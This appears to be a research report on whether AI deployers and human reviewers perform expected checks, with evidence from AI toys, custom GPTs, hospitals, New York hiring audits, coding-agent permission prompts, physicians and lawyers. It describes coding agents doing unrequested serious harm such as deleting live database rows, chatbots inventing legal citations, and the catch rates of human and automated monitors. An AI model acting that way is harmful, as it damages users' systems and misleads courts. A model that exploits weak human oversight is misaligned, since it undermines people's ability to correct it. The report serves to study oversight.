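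Fairplay told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that the removals included products from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs and Alilo, and that a few toys had "slipped through the cracks". Amazon removed whole brands, so its list can't be used to count the toys that gave children unsafe answers. For instance, one of PIRG's complaints about the Curio and Ropet toys was that they listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on.

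Legislators have moved more slowly. In March, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether toy companies were deceptively marketing unsuitable AI toys, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Duckworth's office. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a California law will soon ban the sale of AI chatbot toys for four years.

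### Who found the breaches?

A developer that enforces its policy well should learn about breaches before consumer groups do. OpenAI relies on automated systems, human reviewers and user reports to find misused custom GPTs. For businesses that build on its models, it mentions classifiers and enforcement action. But in its statement to PIRG, OpenAI didn't say how many toymakers it had detected or suspended, and those numbers would mean little without an estimate of how many had broken the rules.

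In the cases that became public, outsiders found the problem and OpenAI responded. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on September 11, 2024. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest removal the researchers had seen in eight months of tracking. OpenAI evidently agreed that most of these chatbots should not have been in the store, but its own checks had either missed them or not yet led to action. The chatbots were not hard to identify, since their names, descriptions or suggested questions revealed the misuse.

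Rodriguez and colleagues got a slower response. They emailed OpenAI evidence of the violations they had found, and after five days OpenAI told them to report each chatbot separately through a public form, which they considered unworkable for so many chatbots. Seven of the reported chatbots disappeared over the following two weeks. The team doesn't explain why OpenAI handled the two reports so differently, though the romantic and academic breaches may have seemed less urgent than fraud or malware.

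OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy over Kumma also became public only after PIRG had published its tests. The model probably ran on OpenAI's own service, since OpenAI was able to suspend access, so the bear's conversations should have passed through systems that OpenAI could monitor. Its classifiers may have flagged some of them earlier, but nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

However, this record is biased against developers, because consumer groups announce what they find, while a company may close an account and tell only the customer. Studies of the store also can't include custom GPTs that OpenAI rejected before publication, so researchers can't calculate what share of breaches the review catches. The evidence shows that OpenAI's enforcement missed obvious breaches, but not that outsiders find most of them.

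Enforcement may also have only a temporary effect. Shen's team observed that five builders created new GPTs after OpenAI removed misused ones from the store. FoloToy's continued use of the GPT-5.1 name raises the same doubt about suspending a business. When opening another account requires only an email address and a credit card, a ban may inconvenience customers without stopping them.

Cost is not a good reason to leave chatbots unchecked. Rodriguez's team collected their initial 821 chatbots in under 25 minutes and spent $10.06 on model use to generate the requests and judge the answers for the 782 they evaluated. That is about 1.3 cents per chatbot, while five minutes of a human reviewer's time costs roughly $1.25. OpenAI could run such a test on the whole store regularly, though it would still need people to handle disputed cases and appeals, which might cost a good deal more.

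### The deployers nobody sampled

Even among OpenAI's custom chatbots, only some appear in the GPT Store. Shen and colleagues report that users created more than three million in the feature's first two months, and the researchers eventually collected about 755,000. The rest, at least three-quarters, may include private chatbots, abandoned experiments and tools that companies built for their own staff. Searching the public store cannot show whether these chatbots follow the rules more or less often than the public ones.

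The toy tests don't establish a general rate either. PIRG got explicit answers from two of seven toys, but it did not choose the seven at random. Even if it had, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all AI toys with this fault would run from about 4% to 71%. The sign-up test concerned five developers' policies and involved no real deployers.

This evidence largely leaves out businesses that build on a model through a developer's paid service or a cloud provider. An insurer may take a usage policy more seriously than the creator of a virtual girlfriend does, because it has lawyers, regulators and a reputation to protect. But the public can't see how the insurer uses the model, and a consumer group can't buy its claims software and test it. Either difference could have the larger effect on whether it follows the policy. Even in a single store, under one company's review, breach rates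 ranged from 7% to 98% depending on the theme, so there is little reason to expect a rate measured in one group of deployers to hold for another.

The researchers also measured what the products did, not how people supervised them. They could ask a chatbot or a toy a question and judge the answer, but they could not see whether a qualified person had reviewed a refused insurance claim. A company whose chatbot answers every question acceptably might still skip every human review that its supplier requires.

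## What checks do organisations run on the AI they build with or buy?

When organisations test a model before choosing it or monitor it after launch, they do so privately, so researchers have mostly had to ask about these checks. New York City is an exception because it requires employers to publish an audit of certain hiring software, so outsiders can look for the results.

### What software builders say they do

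Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied developers who build software on models trained by others. They interviewed 18 of these developers for about an hour each and surveyed 86 practitioners through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, by what went wrong.

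Survey respondents scored each safety action from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). The table groups the main actions by stage. A dash means the survey did not cover the action.

| Stage | Action | Interviewees who described it (of 18) | Average survey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Examine the datasets | 3 | – |
| Choosing a model | Read up on the model's ethics and robustness | 5 | – |
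| Choosing a model | Work out what is sensitive for the intended users | 3 | – |
| Building and testing | Ensure the quality of the data | 9 | 3.25 |
| Building and testing | Follow security practices | 9 | 3.24 |
| Building and testing | Test the model's safety | 14 | 3.07 |
| Building and testing | Refine the model or system repeatedly | 11 | 3.04 |
| Building and testing | Filter inputs and outputs | 7 | – |
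| After launch | Monitor inputs and outputs | 7 | – |
| After launch | Collect users' feedback on safety | 9 | 2.86 |

The scores are close together and can't be converted into a compliance rate. An average of 3.07 for safety testing could mean that nearly everyone does some, or that many people treat it as critical while a few never do it. Gao and colleagues do give a share for the lowest-scoring action, collecting feedback on safety, which 12.8% of respondents never did.

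Interviewees also used "testing" to describe very different amounts of work. One interviewee's team asked the model a few randomly chosen questions and looked at the answers. Another team scored the outputs automatically and passed the worst ones to human evaluators. If a developer asked whether they test for safety, both teams would say yes.

### Trusting the supplier

Gao and colleagues conclude that builders know about the risks but often do too little when preparing a project and choosing a model. Respondents rated the importance of eight safety concerns, and each concern averaged more than 4 out of 5. Almost all respondents (96%) considered it "very important" or "extremely important" to check the data behind a ready-made model. Yet only three of the 18 interviewees described examining datasets, and eight said they relied on the companies supplying models to follow good safety practice.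 An upstream developer that expects customers to catch its model's weaknesses may therefore be selling to customers who rely on the developer to do so.

The evidence of poor practice at this stage is weaker than the conclusion suggests. To keep the survey short, the researchers included only actions that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded the steps that seemed neglected. The finding therefore rests on what 18 people mentioned in interviews. Some may have read a model card without mentioning it, and those who read one may not have learned much. Poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied as the difficulties that survey respondents agreed with most strongly, and the upstream developer is largely responsible for the documentation.

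The incidents suggest that builders may also worry about the wrong things. Respondents gave their lowest importance score to irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too heavily on a model's output, but such use featured in 31% of the incidents. Only four incidents (0.5%) involved the data behind a ready-made model, though the database probably misses many faults in that data because people who report incidents see only the finished product.

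### Hospitals' checks on predictive AI

Hospitals have answered more precise questions. Many use AI to predict, for example, which patients will develop sepsis or miss an appointment. Most of these tools are not foundation models, but hospitals often buy them from a supplier and face a similar problem, because a model that works well elsewhere may not work on their own patients.

A local check can reveal problems that a buyer would want to know about. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes a scheduling tool that clinicians examined at the University of California, San Francisco. The tool used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss an appointment, then double-booked their slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. The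 health system decided to offer help such as transport and flexible hours instead.

In the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey, 61% of hospitals using predictive models in 2023 evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% evaluated them for bias, MedTech Dive reported. For 2024, ONC, the US government's health-technology office, reported figures of 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, and found that 79% monitored or evaluated models after launch.

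Most of this apparent increase comes from a difference in how hospitals were counted. In both years the survey asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated for accuracy and bias, with answers from "all" to "none". The 2024 figures include hospitals that had evaluated only a few models. The 2023 figures almost certainly include only those that had evaluated all or most, because they nearly match ONC's own figures counted that way.

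| Check | Any models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | not asked | 79% | not asked | 58% |

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same shares of hospitals checking all or most of their models in the same surveys. Checking did increase, but by less than the headlines imply, and the increase seems to have come mainly from hospitals that already checked some models and began checking more.

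The survey went to each hospital's chief executive, who was asked to have the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology fill it in. Even so, 15% of respondents in 2024 did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had evaluated them for bias. ONC's figures imply that only about 3% said their hospital had evaluated none of its models for accuracy. According to MedTech Dive, the researchers who produced the 2023 figures warned that hospitals might have overstated what they did because of enthusiasm for AI and concern about bias.

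### Which hospitals check?

For hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, ONC also gave the share of each hospital type that reported checking all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
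| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |

Whether a hospital belonged to a system made much more difference than its size. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked their AI for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The high, nearly identical rates for for-profit hospitals may partly reflect how chains answer surveys, because a policy set at one head office can be counted once for every hospital in the chain.

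In 2023 data, hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to evaluate them than hospitals that relied on a vendor's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Most of an AI developer's customers likewise rely on a model that someone else built.

The checks also tend to go together. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, counted how many of the three checks each hospital performed on most or all of its predictive models in 2024. Among those using such models, 47% performed all three and 33% performed none, leaving only a fifth in between. If the checks had been independent of one another, fewer than 20% of hospitals would have done all three. (These researchers included hospitals whose models were not connected to their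 patient records, so their rates for each check are a few points lower than ONC's.)

Some of the hospitals without regular checks had already adopted generative AI, the kind that foundation models provide. Everson and colleagues' figures imply that among hospitals using predictive models, about 23% of those that had also adopted generative AI performed none of the three checks on most of their predictive models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 rate, most often to write up notes from recordings of consultations. That study measured adoption and not evaluation, so a foundation-model developer cannot work out from the rates above how many hospitals check those notes.

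### Companies deploying AI agents

In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* survey (2026), 21% of companies reported having a mature model for governing autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Mature governance, as Deloitte describes it, includes clear limits on what an agent may decide without human approval, real-time monitoring that flags anomalies, and audit trails. Of the companies surveyed, 74% expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027.

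Deloitte's figure mainly suggests that a developer releasing an agent in 2026 should not assume its customers already have approval rules and monitoring in place. It does not show that four in five companies let agents run unsupervised, because some had hardly begun to use agents, and a company can require approval for every payment without considering its governance mature. Deloitte also sells advice on AI, so a large gap between adoption and governance is good for its business.

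The hospital survey used a much lower standard than Deloitte's, because its 82% included hospitals that had evaluated only one model. If Deloitte had asked companies whether they monitored at least one agent, it might well have found that most did.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

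Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for employers' audits and notices to candidates as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of the 391 employers recorded in autumn 2023, 18 (5%) had posted an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

These figures are not compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process, much as two insurers can classify the same claims software differently under Anthropic's policy. Of 26 employers that answered an email asking about their audits, 23 said the law did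 not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law.

The 5% could be too high or too low. The researchers had deliberately included employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised it. But some documents were hard to find, and the emails turned up two audits that the students had missed. The number of audits found also depends a lot on how hard people look. A month after enforcement began, the researchers had found audits from 14 employers, but in mid-September Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported on only five, despite tips from lawyers and auditors.

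A longer search found more audits, but they were still rare. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, which often includes some automated screening.

The posted audits may also be the most flattering ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected fell below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. They also said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might reasonably fear that publishing a bad result would help someone sue it for discrimination, whereas the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

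### When state auditors repeated the city's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, largely in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

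| Who asked or looked | What they wanted to know | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers emailing employers | Has the employer posted an audit? | 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply |
| Students searching websites | Has the employer posted an audit? | 18 of 391 had |
| The city department | Do 32 posted audits comply? | 1 problem |
| State auditors | Do the same 32 comply? | At least 17 potential problems |

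The last two rows are the most useful because they show different reviewers examining the same documents. According to the Comptroller, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 are potential problems, and several could concern one employer, so they do not mean that 17 of the 32 employers broke the law.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024, which might have looked like good news, much like the fentanyl makers' records of violations. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

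### Asking and looking

The surveys of builders and hospitals share a weakness because both rely on organisations to describe their own practices. The hospital survey has a far better sample. About half of the eligible hospitals responded, and analysts weighted the answers to allow for the rest. Gao's team interviewed 18 people, of whom 13 were among the 667 it contacted through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and five were its own contacts. But a better sample does not make the answers more accurate, and analysts still have to choose what to count. The answers to the 2024 hospital survey can be summarised as 82% of hospitals checking their models' accuracy or as 47% consistently performing all three checks.

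Organisations have little reason to understate how much they check, so a low self-reported rate is more believable than a high one. The 41% for independent hospitals is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The size of any error is hard to estimate because none of the hospital studies compared the answers with records. As a rough comparison, the European chemical inspections found that workers' access to safety information was 14 percentage points lower in practice than on paper.

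Asking also fails when an organisation does not know what AI it has. The Comptroller's 2025 audit of four New York State agencies (BABL AI, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*) found that the state had no inventory of the AI it was using (Bay News 9, *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI*, 2025). New York City publishes a yearly list, but a later state audit noted that it relies on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are using more AI or reporting it better.

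Outside inspection is more convincing, but the New York reviewers mostly inspected paperwork. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the posted audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, which could often have hidden an impact ratio below 0.8. Even when an employer posts an audit on time and in the right place, that doesn't show whether its recruiters will catch the tool's mistakes.

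## How much do people catch when they are asked to review an AI's work?

When a recruiter overrules a hiring tool, outsiders have little evidence to inspect, and they have even less when the recruiter should have overruled it but didn't. The simplest way to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch is to give them work with a known mistake and watch what they do. Researchers have done this with software testers, doctors and members of the public.

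### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, by default it showed a prompt asking the user to approve or refuse before it ran a command or changed a file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people use approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

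Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. An automated check, in which a second AI model examines each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers added little to this check, stopping only six of the 116 commands it let through.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the difference. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the command. Fatigue can't be the main problem in any case, because about five in six testers missed the command even when they were fresh.

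### Would people do better on their own projects?

With more than a thousand testers, chance matters little, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 16%. It is less clear whether the testers behaved as customers do. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped a disk, so a programmer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the testers had no deadline for the software itself. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

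Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. So people do let such actions through on their own projects, but we can't calculate a catch rate from this figure because it leaves out the harmful actions that users refused.

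The company also had a reason to want a low number. It published the experiment to justify making the automated check the default. The check lets the agent work longer without interruption, and the company reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or describe the testers' experience with Claude Code, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger should have been. Still, the result is unflattering to Anthropic, because the prompt had been its own default safeguard.

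An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate in an easier setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had Americans who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond anything the user had asked for. Participants stopped 142 of the 238 unrequested actions (60%) and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so they were not refusing at random.

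They were far more careful about some actions than others. Only four of the 34 stopped the assistant from calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would probably consider harmless, but 27 stopped it from announcing publicly that they were travelling. A single catch rate for "human review" averages out these differences, so a developer would want the rate for the actions that could do the most damage.

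Several differences could explain why these amateurs did so much better than Anthropic's professional testers. The amateurs saw only 18 requests, and more than a third of those were out of bounds. Each prompt described the action in ordinary language and named the recipient or the amount of money, whereas a shell command can be hard even for a programmer to understand. The amateurs spent an average of only about eight seconds on each action.

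Fewer prompts did not make people stricter, however. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. When the system asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. The figures are not fully comparable, because people who had banned a kind of action never saw a prompt for it. Even so, the result suggests that asking less often may not be enough to make people pay attention.

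### Prompts and plans

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, had put the figure at 93%. Users may have become less attentive since then, or the models may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted the same way both times.

Neither figure measures how much people catch. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a dangerous command (an invented number). A perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Real users approve fewer than either, so they must be refusing many commands for reasons other than danger. If most requests are harmless, the approval rate would be high, and much the same, whether or not people read them.

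Users' settings are more informative, because users have to choose to change them. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off. In June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. An upstream developer that relied on its prompts for oversight would therefore have been relying on many people who had opted out of them. Anthropic could at least measure this, because users review the work in its own software.

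When Claude Code sets out a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, but they reject only 3% of individual permission requests. The same customers evidently do review some things seriously.

One likely reason is that users see a plan while they are still thinking about the task, but have moved on to something else by the time a permission prompt appears. A plan also concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best, and rejecting it changes everything that follows, while refusing a single command may change much less. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They argue that permission systems should distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since these may only reflect fatigue.

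But rejecting a plan is often just part of drafting it. A user who sends one back because it omits a feature has not caught anything dangerous, so neither the 39% nor the 3% is a catch rate. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents and asked why they step in. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These answers fit the idea that people mainly check whether they are getting what they asked for, though risky commands may also be rarer than misunderstandings.

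How much people catch seems to depend more on the type of review than on the type of person. In a survey, 61% of the 105 programmers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other programmers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Programmers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. These are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, though unflattering ones.

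Some users who click through prompts supervise in other ways. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. This can work well when a task drifts off course, but it comes too late to stop a command that deletes files in a second.

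Reviewing an insurer's refused claims looks more like answering prompts than reviewing a plan. The recommendations arrive one after another, most are probably right, and a wrong refusal does not stop the insurer from getting what it wants. An adjuster has expertise that a hurried programmer may lack, but the programmers in these studies had expertise too.

### Doctors with wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of qualified reviewer that Anthropic's policy calls for. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

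The AI raised physicians' average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. With its help, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The overall gain would matter most to a hospital deciding whether to use the system, but finding out whether doctors catch the AI's errors requires looking only at the cases where it was wrong.

In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). The most important factor was whether the AI's sources seemed to support its answer. When no source appeared to support the wrong answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but when at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians were not randomly assigned to see convincing or unconvincing sources. Still, the citations seem to have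 made some errors harder to catch, even though AI products commonly include them to make checking easier.

The 65% also excludes decisions in which the physician was wrong to begin with. The study's counts imply 44 decisions in which the physician and the AI were both initially wrong, and none of those ended with the right answer. So when the AI was wrong, physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions, or about a third. Even this may overstate how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary practice, because the physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, while an adjuster who opens a file already marked "refuse" has no earlier judgement to defend.

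Even people trained in AI can miss its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions given to one group, whose diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower.

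The way a product presents its advice can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a similar trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, planting errors in three of six cases. Half also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and saw a traffic-light rating for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers the physicians' reasoning on all six cases, so it doesn't measure how many of the planted errors they caught.

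An older experiment suggests that experience also helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, though not enough to catch them reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 46%. When it was correct, both groups rated about 80% correctly.

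The table shows these results alongside those from the two experiments on AI agents. For the doctors, "stopped" means they gave the right answer when the AI's was wrong.

| Study | Reviewers | How much was wrong | Wrong items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One command per session | 14% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | 92 of 736 answers | 34% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 suggestions | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
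| Yan | 34 members of the public | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

Reviewers tended to catch a larger share of errors in studies where errors were more common. The studies differ in so many other ways that this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense that people who keep finding mistakes will keep looking for them. If so, most experiments probably overestimate how well people review a good model's work in daily use, where serious errors may be much rarer than one in eight.

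People can review an AI's work well when correcting it is the whole task. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Omissions were particularly hard to spot because clinicians had to notice something that was not on the page.

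### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, and they can confirm that a case exists by looking it up. Yet in June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, based on a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris.

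Most of these decisions concern people representing themselves, not the qualified professionals a developer has in mind as reviewers. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 US cases in the database at the start of June, and about 40% of them, or roughly 420, involve attorneys.

Some lawyers have failed to catch false material in their own court filings. New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case contained police testimony invented by ChatGPT (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). In Delaware, three lawyers had a duty to check a brief that cited false authorities, and none of them stopped it. A judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct, but sanctioned only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, though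 he accepted responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

These cases show that lawyers sometimes fail to do even an easy check, despite having a licence, a clear duty and the threat of public embarrassment. We can't calculate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. To use two invented totals, 420 failures would be about one in 240 if lawyers had filed 100,000 such documents in the United States by June 2026, and about one in 24,000 if they had filed ten million. To calculate a catch rate, we would also need to know how many false citations lawyers found and deleted before filing, which court records don't show.

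The number of failures is uncertain too. UNC Law Library notes that the public sees only the cases where someone was caught and the court reported it. Charlotin's database includes decisions where a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus some where this was only alleged. In early June, when it had 1,058 US cases, the legal research service Lexis had attached warnings to 889 and its competitor Westlaw to 797. A British tracker that reached 100 cases in October counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

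For the same reasons, the rising count doesn't prove that lawyers are becoming more careless. More lawyers may be using AI, or judges may be checking citations more closely. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that newer models put more citations in each document and cite less familiar cases, which are harder to verify. Its automated checker also found citation errors in briefs written before language models existed, so not every bad citation comes from failing to review an AI's work.

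The database is just as limited as a guide to which lawyers will miss an AI's mistakes. In a sample of 114 cases, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that half of the 129 firms involved were solo practices and another 39.5% had between two and 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less because they have nobody to share the work with. But they may also file a large share of all briefs, use AI more, or be less able to settle a mistake quietly before a judge writes about it. To forecast failures by firm size, an AI developer would need to know how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file without incident.

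In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filings to include a verification that the authorities cited exist and are accurate. This may well prompt some lawyers to check their citations, but someone will still have to look up the cases to find out whether the verification is true.

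## Why are expected checks skipped, and can a developer predict where?

A lawyer who signs Florida's verification without looking up the cases may be short of time, too trusting of the software, or unaware that chatbots invent citations. The court can't tell which from the signature, but a training course would help only the lawyer who didn't know. An AI developer that wants to forecast its customers' oversight also needs to know why people skip checks, because the reason affects where the next failures are likely.

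### Instructions that do not get through

Some deployers skip a check because nobody there knows about it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, a customer accepts the licence for another company's model by using the model for the first time, even if nobody has read the licence. An organisation that wants to read the terms first has to block access itself.

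Other people receive the instructions but can't follow them, like the trained hospital staff who struggled with their endoscope manuals. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study of software builders described earlier, identifies a lack of concrete guidance as the builders' main difficulty. Without such guidance, teams vary widely in how thoroughly they guard against failures.

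Clearer instructions should help in these cases, but they would have helped much less in the fentanyl programme, where most prescribers could already state the rule.

### Time, attention and judgement

Checks also take time, which is one reason hospital staff skipped brushing endoscopes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that something similar happens with AI agents. Anthropic used Claude to classify tool calls, the actions by which an agent runs code, sends a message or uses another program. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones. Anthropic says one likely explanation is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

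People also struggle to keep looking for errors that rarely appear. Suppose two of the 2,000 recommendations that an insurer's adjusters review each month are wrong. An adjuster reads about 1,000 correct ones for each mistake, and if she misses it, she may never find out, so skimming seems to her to work. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

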